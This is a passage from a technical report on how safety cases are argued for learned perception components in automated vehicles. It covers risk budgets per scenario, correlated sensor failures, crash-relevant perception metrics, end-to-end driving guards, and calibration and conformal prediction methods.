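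The example ends with component verification. It does not include tests in the vehicle or experience on the road, and it assumes that engineers deal with hardware failures elsewhere. It illustrates well what a developer has to argue, but it is not enough on its own to approve a vehicle.

### A complete case in a simulator

Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, a driver-assistance system (not an ADS) that brakes automatically for pedestrians. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers rule out any use in a real vehicle. They kept its ODD as simple as they could, limiting it to a rural road on a clear day, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case required all 34 documents, data sets and other items that AMLAS prescribed at the time.

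SMIRK's requirement to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 per cent accuracy repeats a threshold from the AMLAS guidance, where it was an example for another system. Borg and colleagues kept it after a feasibility analysis and system tests. This work supports the threshold for SMIRK's empty road, but does not show what a busy street would require.

In the independent tests, which used 208,884 images, the detector missed pedestrians within 50 metres in 0.18 per cent of images, against a limit of 7 per cent. But its false detections within 80 metres came to 0.21 per cent of images, above the limit of 0.1 per cent. The team also built an anomaly detector, which rejects anything that looks too different from the training data. With it, false detections fell to 0.015 per cent, while misses rose about 18-fold to 3.2 per cent. Both figures were within their limits, so the component passed.

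The results are less reassuring when broken down by type of pedestrian. The test images show three people, a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker. The anomaly detector added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the road worker, probably because nobody in the training data was dressed like him. If he appears in about a third of the images at that distance, the component missed him roughly 8 per cent of the time, which is above the 7 per cent limit. One of Borg and colleagues' requirements is to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. They checked the limit separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and found a miss rate of 0.81 per cent.

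SMIRK did better in tests of the whole system, where braking doesn't depend on a single image. It braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the road worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car.

False alarms were also easier to avoid in the simulator. It contains only objects placed by a script, so the team tested for unnecessary braking with cubes, cones and other simple shapes, whereas a real road has bins, posters and reflections. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what their results show about objects other than pedestrians.

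### Where the uncertainty lies

Burton and Herd offer a way to describe such weaknesses. Let A stand for the assumptions about the vehicle and its surroundings, and G for a guarantee about the model's output, such as locating hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres. The model is acceptably safe if

P(G | A) ≥ AC,

where AC is the success rate that the acceptance criterion demands. The probability has to weight each input by how often it occurs in the ODD.

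Nobody knows those frequencies exactly, so engineers estimate the failure rate from a sample. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in ordinary conditions and 10 per cent on rainy nights. If rainy nights make up 5 per cent of the test data, the measured miss rate is 1.45 per cent. In a city where they make up 30 per cent of encounters, the same detector misses 3.7 per cent, more than twice the measured rate.

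The argument has four sources of uncertainty. The specification may be incomplete, as any definition of a pedestrian is. The data may be unrepresentative or wrongly labelled. The model may give different outputs for two almost identical images, and its confidence scores may not match how often it is right.

The fourth place is the evidence itself. Burton and Herd sort doubts about it into four levels, taken from the economist Sheila Dow. Level 1 is pure chance variation, and level 2 is the statistical uncertainty left by a limited number of tests. Level 3 is doubt about whether the evidence is complete and relevant, and level 4 is doubt about whether anyone understands the situation well enough to judge. More testing of the same kind reduces only the statistical uncertainty. For example, testing on a million images of summer streets gives a very precise miss rate for summer but hardly reduces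 doubt about the miss rate in winter.

These doubts build on one another, as anomaly detectors show. To judge whether a detector works, engineers need to know which inputs count as normal, which requires a good description of pedestrians and their surroundings. SMIRK's anomaly detector rejected every cone and cube it should have rejected, but it also rejected many images of a man in work clothes. Burton and Herd suggest requiring the model to detect all obstacles, human or not, so that less depends on the definition of a pedestrian. They also recommend restricting where the vehicle drives and continuing to collect observations after deployment.

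### Can such a case convince?

Burton and Herd think a convincing argument for a system as complex as automated driving may be possible if the surroundings and the task are uncertain but engineers understand the model well. They think it may also be possible if the model is opaque but its task is simple and well defined. If the surroundings, the task and the model are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing case "not conceivable" with the methods available in 2023. A deep network that has to recognise pedestrians from camera images on any city street comes close to that description.

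The best argument for this view is that testing can't make up for a missing specification. Engineers can measure how often a detector misses the pedestrians in their data, but not how often it will miss kinds of pedestrian that nobody thought to include. The developers of AMLAS acknowledge part of the problem. They believe their method can support a compelling case, but the open questions they list include how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the criteria for data on safety grounds.

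A developer could reply that the safety case is for the whole vehicle, which does not have to rely on one detector. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 100, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. The developer can also reduce the vehicle's speed and keep it off difficult roads. An argument based on test statistics doesn't require anyone to understand how the network works. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* reports that its statistical methods apply largely regardless of the underlying technology, but that learned components need extra care, for example to avoid overfitting. An overfitted model fits its training data too closely and does worse on new data.

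This is a good reply, but each part depends on something hard to show. The failures of two sensors are rarely independent. If heavy spray or some other condition makes both fail in one of every 1,000 encounters, they will miss the same person more than ten times as often as calculated. A vehicle that must avoid certain conditions has to recognise them, which is another perception task. The statistics apply on the road only if the test data resemble the conditions there.

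Even so, a convincing case seems achievable for a slow shuttle with several kinds of sensor on a fixed route, where engineers can study every crossing. Burton and Herd's doubts still hold for a camera-based detector that must work on any street without other sensors. Better networks make fewer mistakes, but engineers still can't tell from them which situations are missing from the tests. SMIRK and the stop-sign detector do not resolve these doubts, because SMIRK drives on an empty simulated road and the stop-sign detector is never used in a vehicle.

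Burton and Herd propose starting with tight restrictions and relaxing them as experience reduces the uncertainty. Each time, the developer would have to repeat the assurance work and re-examine the argument for the wider conditions. If experience contradicts an assumption in the safety case, the developer may have to restrict the vehicle further, or withdraw it until a new argument accounts for the finding.

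## How does a target for the vehicle become a requirement on a learned component?

A limit on injuries per kilometre is of little use to engineers training a pedestrian detector, who need to know how often it may miss a pedestrian. ISO 21448 suggests that developers of systems at level 3 and above derive such figures from the vehicle's acceptance criterion, but according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, the standard is vague about how. The paper describes the method BMW used for its first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

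### A budget for every scenario family

The total risk is a sum over scenario families:

R = Σ Eᵢ · fᵢ · hᵢ

Here Eᵢ is the exposure, or how often per kilometre the vehicle meets scenario family i, fᵢ is the probability that the vehicle mishandles an encounter, and hᵢ is the probability that such a failure seriously injures someone. The acceptance criterion sets the limit on R. The developer gives each family a share of that limit and solves for fᵢ.

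Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per kilometre, and the developer allots 3 × 10⁻⁸ of it to pedestrians who step into the vehicle's path. The vehicle meets one every 1,000 kilometres (E = 0.001), and one failure in 50 causes a serious injury (h = 0.02), since the pedestrian usually jumps clear or the vehicle is already slow. The allowed failure probability per encounter is then

f = 3 × 10⁻⁸ / (0.001 × 0.02) = 1.5 × 10⁻³.

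Prediction, planning and braking can also fail, so the developer allocates only half of the allowed failure rate to perception. The sensors and their detectors together may miss a pedestrian in at most 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters, or three in 4,000.

The formula does not determine the shares. A developer with excellent brakes could reasonably give perception more than half. But a developer could also keep adjusting them until every component passes, so the safety case should explain the shares.

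BMW splits h into the probability of a collision and the probability that a collision injures someone. Its engineers can estimate exposure from customer vehicle data, collisions from simulation, and injuries from accident statistics and crash simulations. For a situation that lasts, such as following a truck, they replace the number of encounters with the share of driving time, and the failure probability with a failure rate per hour.

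If a scenario is so rare or harmless that even certain failure (f = 1) would use only a small part of the budget, BMW can accept it. Otherwise the engineers write a safety requirement or change the product, for instance by excluding the scenario from the ODD. A smaller ODD usually reduces risk the most, but it can also tighten the acceptance criterion. If the criterion is a comparison with human drivers, and people crash less in the conditions that remain, the vehicle has to beat a lower crash rate.

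Multiplying averages can also understate the risk when one condition affects several factors. Suppose half of the pedestrian encounters happen at night. The vehicle mishandles 0.05 per cent of encounters by day and 0.25 per cent at night. A mishandled encounter causes serious injury 1 per cent of the time by day and 3 per cent at night. The averages are still 0.15 and 2 per cent, as in the calculation above, but the true risk is 4 × 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, a third more than the family's share. In such cases BMW uses cautious estimates, splits the scenario or builds a more detailed model.

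A requirement on perception must also specify what counts as a miss. Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* gives a sample requirement to detect pedestrians on the roadway within 10 metres, with a delay of at most 0.5 seconds, a position error of at most half a metre, and a miss probability of at most 10⁻⁹. The distance and delay tie the requirement to the vehicle's ability to stop. This probability limit is 750,000 times stricter than the one in the worked example, and if it applies to each encounter, demonstrating it directly would take 3 billion encounters without a miss.

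### When two sensors miss the same pedestrian

As in the earlier example, two detectors each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians, but here one uses a camera and the other a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The vehicle brakes if either one reports somebody. Neither detector would meet the requirement alone. If their failures are independent, they meet it together, because both miss in 10⁻⁴ of encounters and the limit is 7.5 × 10⁻⁴. If a tenth of each detector's misses have a common cause, the joint miss rate rises to 0.001 + 0.009², or about 1.1 × 10⁻³, and the pair no longer meets the requirement.

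Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a general approximation for two detectors that each fail with a small probability p:

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²,

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The common cause in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1, and the requirement allows only about 0.065.

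Gottschalk and his co-authors also measured the correlation between pairs of small neural networks that classified handwritten letters. It was 0.71 when both networks learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from separate ones. Giving the networks different architectures or starting weights made almost no difference. A training penalty for shared errors could bring the correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Showing the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively, though not enough for the full benefit of redundancy. These are toy tasks, so the numbers don't carry over to a camera and a lidar on a road, but the results do show that separate training is a poor reason to assume independence.

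Real sensors also tend to fail together. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compares a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same driving scenes, with 187,544 labelled objects. Within 10 metres, the camera detector missed 18.7 per cent of objects and the lidar detector 15.6 per cent. If these failures were independent, 2.9 per cent of objects would be missed by both, but the actual figure was 5.2 per cent, which implies a correlation of about 0.16. Over all distances, both missed 31.2 per cent of objects, compared with 21.3 per cent expected under independence. Distance is a common cause of misses, because a faraway object is small in the image and reflects few laser pulses. The miss rates are high partly because they count single frames and include partly hidden objects, so the excess over independence is more informative than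 the rates themselves.

Light can be another common cause. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that strong light overexposed the camera and saturated the lidar at the same time, and that safety violations became much more frequent. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort sensor faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. They point out that public data sets for difficult conditions concentrate on weather. A correlation measured on such data could therefore miss a shared software fault. Developers could test for such effects with their toolkit, which has 94 routines for adding faults to camera, lidar and radar recordings.

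Developers have a strong incentive to assume that the detectors fail independently, because they then need much less testing. Showing directly that both detectors miss the same pedestrian in fewer than 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters takes about 4,000 encounters without a joint miss, or 4 million kilometres at one encounter per 1,000 kilometres. If the failures are independent, developers need only show that each detector misses the pedestrian in fewer than 2.7 per cent of encounters. That takes about 135 encounters without a miss by either detector, or 135,000 kilometres.

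The BMW framework includes a similar example with three sensors, in which the vehicle brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. Under this rule, a single false alarm can't trigger the brakes and a single miss can't prevent braking. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. If the sensors fail independently, the calculated probability that the vote fails is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100 times as much data. BMW's engineers assume independence only for a first analysis.

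Gottschalk and his co-authors calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) would let developers claim a lower validation target for redundant sensors, but only if they first analyse shared failure modes or use a statistical model that allows for dependent errors. Developers can instead design for independence. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) objects to merging camera, radar and lidar data into one picture of the surroundings, and proposes separate channels that could each drive the vehicle safely. That removes faults in the merging software, but strong light can still affect both channels. In the worked example, the safest course is to count joint misses over the 4 million kilometres. Engineers can replay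 the recordings through each new version of the detectors instead of driving the distance again.

### Why a good detection score is not enough

The requirement of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ applies to encounters, whereas average precision, the usual score for detectors, is calculated from objects in single frames. Random misses in 5 per cent of frames may be harmless, because tracking software, which follows objects from frame to frame, fills short gaps. If the same misses all fall on one pedestrian, the vehicle may never brake for that person.

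Even a short gap in detection can be dangerous at speed. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the perception system lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds during motorway driving, and 27.3 per cent of the runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average.

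Average precision gives a pedestrian 15 metres ahead in the lane no more weight than one behind a fence. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) counts an object as relevant only if minimum rules of behaviour require the vehicle to react to it. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead rates each error by how much the vehicle would have to brake or swerve to avoid a collision. In the model in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), equally likely perception failures do more harm away from intersections when the vehicle drives fast, but more harm at intersections when it drives slowly.

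The planner, which chooses the vehicle's path and speed, can absorb a perception error or amplify it. In one example from *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), the vehicle should have braked gently behind another car, but noise in the perception data made it brake abruptly, with about 100 times the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion et al., 2020) therefore scores detections by how much they change the planner's output. People who compared detection results for the same scene agreed with this score more often than with the usual ones. The drawback for a safety case is that changing the planner can change a detector's score even when the detector stays the same.

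Some evidence supports the usual scores. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compares detectors' scores with the results of simulated driving. The planner-based measure had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of collisions, and measures derived from average precision correlated more strongly. The simulations used a single planner, so the measures might rank differently with another. Average precision seems a sensible way to choose between two detectors, but a developer who knows which detector leads to fewer collisions still doesn't know whether either leads to few enough.

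### From missed frames to crashes

Two groups have tried to calculate a component requirement from a vehicle target. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), of Intel and Mobileye, reason that a miss leads to a crash only if it coincides with a dangerous situation, such as driving close behind a slower car. To estimate the crash rate, they multiply the rate of severe misses by the share of time the vehicle spends in such situations. That share was about 20 per cent in 150 hours of drone recordings from German motorways. Human drivers on those motorways have a crash with severe or fatal injuries roughly every 130,000 hours. To go 100,000 hours between such crashes, an automated vehicle could have at most one severe miss every 20,000 hours.

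They leave out false alarms, which matter less on motorways. At 130 km/h, a false alarm that causes one second of hard braking leads to a severe collision only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 metres away.

Oboril and colleagues then tested a published lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recordings. It had three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. Counting every frame as a separate error gives 12 errors an hour and a severe crash every 25 minutes. These figures are weak evidence about any real vehicle, because the detector was an academic one with a single sensor and the calculation assumes that the car ahead is always standing still. Counting the misses as three events instead lowers the rate to about two an hour, which is still some 40,000 times too high. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not distinguish one long miss from many short ones.

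Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, build duration into the requirement. Their safety case template pairs each hazardous scenario with the sequence of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. They work through one scenario, in which a vehicle with a lidar detector approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h:

1. Calculation and simulation show that a crash requires an interruption in braking of at least 0.48 seconds, or five frames at ten frames per second.
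2. The tracker remembers the car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames.
3. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. If the detector misses each frame independently with probability q, the chance of at least 14 misses is Σ C(55, k) qᵏ (1 − q)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55.
4. Tests supply q, separately for ordinary and crowded scenes.

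The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5 per cent of 67 crowded ones. Salay and colleagues raised these figures to 6.7 and 11 per cent to allow for chance. The raised figures give an upper limit on the crash probability of about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes account for nearly nine-tenths of this limit, although they make up only about 4 per cent of the data and the detector did slightly better in them. Their share is large because the sample is small, so testing more crowded scenes would lower the limit even if the detector stayed the same.

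One crash in 10,000 approaches is far too many for a real vehicle. Salay and colleagues assume a junction every 500 metres with a stopped car at each one, so this rate would mean a crash every 5,000 kilometres. Those assumptions are deliberately cautious, but they also treat misses in successive frames as independent, which is not cautious. They concede that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector misses one car in 1,000 in every frame, the average miss rate rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the crash probability rises by about 1 in 1,000, ten times the calculated limit.

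The template is still useful because it shows what a developer has to redo after a change. Retraining the detector changes only the miss rates per frame. The 14-frame limit stays the same until the developer changes the tracker, the speed or the brakes. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same template, scenario and limit in its safety case for a camera detector with a monitor that checks for unreliable perception during driving.

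### When one network does all the driving

In an end-to-end system, a single network turns sensor data into a path or driving commands. Developers can still require the vehicle to mishandle no more than 1.5 × 10⁻³ of pedestrian encounters, but they can't allocate half of that limit to perception, because the network has no separate perception component. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) says such systems are displacing designs with separate components. It predicts that they will spread first in supervised form, as in Tesla's FSD Supervised, where a human driver watches the road and can intervene. Without that driver, the safety case needs something else to catch the network's mistakes.

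One proposal is to add a checking layer, in which simpler software with known rules limits the network's driving commands. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) presents a guard with five rules, each of which sets a bound on throttle, brake or steering. The rules come from established models, such as one for the distance a vehicle must keep from the car ahead. The guard needs no training and works with any end-to-end model that outputs scene information, such as the positions of other vehicles.

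That dependence is also the guard's main weakness. If the network mishandles 1 in 100 pedestrian encounters, the guard has to prevent 85 per cent of those failures for the vehicle to meet its limit. But if the network never detected the pedestrian in half of them, a guard that relies on the network's output can prevent at most 50 per cent, because it can't react to a pedestrian missing from that output. A separate detector for the guard could solve this, but it would need its own miss-rate requirement and evidence that it doesn't fail together with the network. The developer would then have a second perception component to test, though a simpler one might suffice.

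Engineers can inspect a network's intermediate outputs, such as a list of detected objects, but testing the list doesn't test the driving, because the network may report a pedestrian correctly and still drive on. *Safe2Drive* (2026) uses simulation to look for cases in which models could observe a hazard but acted unsafely. It has 100 scenarios: 75 with roadworks, 10 with jaywalking pedestrians and 15 with hidden pedestrians or other vulnerable road users. The tests revealed unsafe behaviour that good overall scores on existing benchmarks can hide.

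Tests of the whole system don't require an account of what happens inside the network, and they suit end-to-end driving best. They also need many more encounters than current benchmarks contain. Passing all 10 jaywalking scenarios would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that a model fails in fewer than 26 per cent of such encounters, even if the scenarios were a random sample. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below the limit of 1.5 × 10⁻³ would take about 2,000 encounters without a failure. Developers have to run these encounters on the road or in a simulator, because a driving model's actions change what happens next and a replayed recording can't reflect that. If they use a simulator, they also have to show that it is realistic enough.

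*DriveSafer* (2026) tries to make the network itself safer by penalising unsafe behaviour in training and steering the model away from it during driving. This cut catastrophic failures, meaning scenes with a score of zero, by 48 per cent on the NAVSIM benchmark, but the method has not yet been tested on a vehicle. The improvement is valuable, but a safety case needs the remaining failure rate in encounters like those on the road, which a relative reduction on a benchmark doesn't provide.

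Critics doubt that the evidence so far supports a safety case. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that most public papers offer better benchmark results but few formal guarantees, and concludes that a practical system will probably need runtime checks around the learned planner. The paper on the five-rule guard adds that end-to-end models often rely on statistical patterns in their training data instead of the facts that make traffic safe, so competence on familiar routes doesn't carry over to rare situations. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) offers templates, developed with a model called SimLingo, for organising the evidence about models that combine images, language and driving actions. A developer who uses these templates still has to show how often the vehicle fails.

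## What does calibration contribute to the argument?

A failure rate describes average performance, but the software that controls a vehicle at a crossing has to decide how far to rely on a single prediction. Most learned components attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each prediction. A component is calibrated if its confidence matches how often its predictions are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of how detectors perform in new surroundings, gives the example that about 80 per cent of predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

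Training doesn't guarantee such a match, which is one of the doubts that Burton and Herd raise about learned components. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, compare confidence with accuracy in each bin, and average the differences:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, N the total number, accₘ the share of the bin's predictions that are correct, and confₘ the bin's average confidence. An ECE of 0.05 means confidence differs from accuracy by 5 percentage points on average.

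Calibration and accuracy are different properties. A model that guesses whether pedestrians will cross is perfectly calibrated but useless if it always gives a confidence of 0.50 and is right half the time. If it always gives 0.70 and is right 95 per cent of the time, it is accurate but badly calibrated.

### Day and night

Suppose a model predicts whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step into the road, and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.90. In daylight, which accounts for 90 per cent of encounters, it is right 92 per cent of the time. At night it is right 72 per cent of the time. (No real vehicle could tolerate such error rates, but they keep the arithmetic simple.)

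The model states a confidence of 0.90 and is correct in 828 of 900 encounters by day and 72 of 100 at night. Its pooled accuracy is also 0.90, so the ECE is zero. But the model is overconfident by 18 points at night, and the pooled figure hides this because the model is slightly underconfident by day.

The same vehicle then moves to a city where 40 per cent of encounters happen at night. The model and its accuracy by day and at night haven't changed, but pooled accuracy falls to 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.84, and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.06.

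If the developer lowers every confidence to 0.84, pooled confidence matches pooled accuracy again, but the model is then underconfident by 8 points in daylight and still overconfident by 12 at night. Correcting to 0.92 by day and 0.72 at night would work in both cities, provided that nights in one resemble nights in the other. The developer therefore has to measure calibration separately for different slices of the ODD, and choosing those slices is itself a problem.

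### Objects without a confidence

An object detector differs from this model because it can fail to produce any output. If it misses a pedestrian, there is no box and no confidence to compare. For detectors, the accuracy in the formula is therefore precision, the share of reported objects that are real, and the calibration error excludes missed objects.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* that a detector can stay well calibrated while finding far fewer people. They trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them on clear scenes and on a second data set with fog, rain, snow and night. For the smallest detector, YOLOv8n, the calibration error was 0.016 in clear weather and 0.014 at night, but its mean average precision fell by 57.5 per cent. It found 45 per cent of people in the clear scenes and only 25 per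 cent at night, while the share of its person detections that were correct rose slightly, from 69 to 73 per cent. A developer who looked only at calibration would have missed this decline, though some of it may come from the change of data set.

Other detectors in the study were poorly calibrated even before conditions worsened. The calibration error of Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. The error of DETR, a transformer-based detector, rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night.

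A low expected calibration error (ECE) can also result from a large number of low-confidence boxes. Suppose a detector outputs 1,000 boxes. Of these, 950 have a confidence of 0.02, and 19 of them contain a real object. The other 50 have a confidence of 0.90, and 30 of them contain a real object. The ECE is only 0.015 because the 950 low-confidence boxes are perfectly calibrated, yet the boxes most likely to affect the driving are overconfident by 30 percentage points. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) reduces this effect by discarding boxes below a minimum confidence and averaging the results for minimums from 0.05 to 0.60. It also averages over object classes, so that cars do not outweigh rarer road users.

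The position of a box needs a stated uncertainty too, because an error of 30 centimetres can place a pedestrian on the pavement instead of in the road, and because tracking software gives more weight to measurements with a small stated error. Beemelmanns and colleagues train their detectors to output a variance for each coordinate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 68 per cent of true positions should lie within one standard deviation of the estimate and 95 per cent within about two. The researchers compare the expected and actual shares at every confidence level and call the average gap the miscalibration area. This measure again covers only objects that the detector found.

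### Correcting the confidence

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. A detector computes a raw score z for each box and converts it into a confidence with the function 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Engineers divide every z by a single number T, the temperature, which they choose so that the confidences best fit the outcomes on labelled data the detector has not trained on. With T = 2, for example, confidences of 0.90 and 0.60 become 0.75 and 0.55. The ranking of the boxes by confidence stays the same, so the detector finds no additional objects.

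In the day and night example, temperature scaling on the pooled data from the first city would change nothing, because the best T is 1. Calibration within groups solves this by fitting a separate temperature for each group. Daylight would get T = 0.90, which raises the confidence to 0.92, and night would get T = 2.33, which lowers it to 0.72. However, each group needs enough labelled data of its own.

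Beemelmanns and colleagues tested such corrections on a camera detector and a lidar detector, with driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. They grouped objects by class and compared temperature scaling with isotonic regression, which replaces the single temperature with a flexible curve that never decreases. They also developed a version that takes familiarity into account. It measures how closely the network's internal description of an object resembles those of correctly detected objects in the training data, and adjusts the confidence accordingly. The calibration errors of the camera detector, in per cent, were:

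| Correction, fitted for each class | Ordinary scenes | Corrupted scenes | Trained in Boston, tested in Singapore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 10.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3 | 10.3 | 8.5 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| Isotonic regression with familiarity | 3.0 | 7.2 | 3.6 |

The corrupted scenes contain artificial disturbances of the camera and lidar data at three levels of severity. All the corrections still helped in these scenes, but the error after isotonic regression was more than twice as high as in ordinary scenes. For the lidar detector, it almost quadrupled, from 1.9 to 7.1 per cent. Measuring familiarity made a clear difference in Singapore but hardly any in the corrupted scenes. For box positions in Singapore, the miscalibration area was 10.1 per cent uncorrected, 8.6 per cent after temperature scaling and 8.4 per cent with familiarity.

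These results fit the warning in *Generalization Under Scrutiny* that temperature scaling and related methods assume labelled data from the same distribution as the inputs on the road. A developer entering a new city has such data only after driving there and labelling the recordings. The survey adds that calibration can get worse even after engineers successfully adapt the rest of a detector to its new surroundings.

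### Conformal prediction

Temperature scaling comes with no guarantee. Conformal prediction does, and according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), it works with any trained model and needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Instead of a single answer, the method outputs a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. *PUNCC*, a paper on a software library for the method, gives a recipe in three steps. For a traffic-sign classifier and a probability of 90 per cent, it might run as follows:

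1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits an image, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigns to it.
2. Compute this score for the correct answers on 99 labelled images, and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.65.
3. For each new image, keep every sign whose score is at most 0.65, which means every sign with a probability of at least 0.35.

The guarantee depends on the new image coming from the same source as the 99. Its score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration images and the new image would not change the probability of the data. If the 99 images come from a mixture of weather and the vehicle then drives through an hour of rain, the condition fails because the next image is not a random draw from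 that mixture. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on uncertainty in machine learning, also cautions that the sets may contain the truth less often than promised when the data change.

Even when exchangeability holds, the 90 per cent guarantee is an average over all images. If a tenth of the images are taken at night, prediction sets that contain the right sign 92 per cent of the time by day and 72 per cent at night still satisfy it.

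The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets that engineers could have drawn, whereas a vehicle uses a predictor calibrated on just one. With 99 calibration images, a particular predictor's true coverage varies around 90 per cent with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose a guarantee for the single predictor, which is closer to what a safety case needs when a slice has little data.

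An extension called conformal risk control can cover missed objects, which the calibration error leaves out. Engineers set a budget α for the share of objects that the detector may miss, then choose the highest confidence cut-off τ for which

n / (n + 1) · R(τ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration images and R(τ) the average share of objects missed in them at that cut-off. With 99 images and a budget of 20 per cent, R may be at most 19.2 per cent. The small margin allows for the new image.

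Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, applied this to a larger YOLO detector. A cut-off calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night, against a budget of 20 per cent. Separate cut-offs for each condition brought misses within the budget, but at night they produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, more than any vehicle could brake for. The detector also missed 11 to 18 per cent of objects however low the cut-off was set, so a developer who needed a miss rate of 5 per cent would have to improve the detector or add another sensor.

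### Uncertainty wrappers

Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, takes a different approach. Its uncertainty wrapper treats the learned model as a black box and estimates the risk of error from the circumstances. Kläs and Sembach, who introduced the method, distinguish three sources of uncertainty: the limits of the model itself, the quality of the input, and use outside the intended scope. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, built a wrapper for a traffic-sign classifier:

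1. They listed nine factors that degrade an image, including rain, darkness, haze, motion blur and a steamed-up lens.
2. They trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these factors, to sort the images into groups with similar error rates.
3. They ran the classifier on separate calibration data and counted the errors in each group, after simplifying the tree until every group had at least 200 images.
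4. For each group, they calculated an upper limit on the error rate that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.

On the road, the wrapper would look up the group for the current image and output that group's limit. A separate check, for example of GPS position, would show whether the vehicle had left the area that the data represent. Engineers can read the tree and object to it, which is an advantage in a safety case. However, a little more rain can move an image into another group and change the estimate abruptly. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) addresses this problem.

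The limit depends on the amount of data as well as on the classifier. A group of 200 images with no errors gets a limit of 3.4 per cent, and reaching 0.72 per cent takes about 960 error-free images. Groß and colleagues reached 0.72 per cent for 65.9 per cent of cases, although the classifier was wrong on 7.9 per cent of single images. They did so by taking a majority vote over successive images of the same sign and adding factors such as how many of the images agreed. Multiplying the error probabilities of successive images, as if they were independent, made the estimates badly overconfident, because rain or a dirty lens affects the whole series.

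The same dependence weakens the study's own guarantee. The calibration data came from only 392 series of photographs of German signs, each altered in 28 ways to simulate different conditions. If the calculation treats these images as independent, the limits are too low. The study also left out the scope check because all the test images lay within the intended scope, so it doesn't show how the wrapper would perform abroad.

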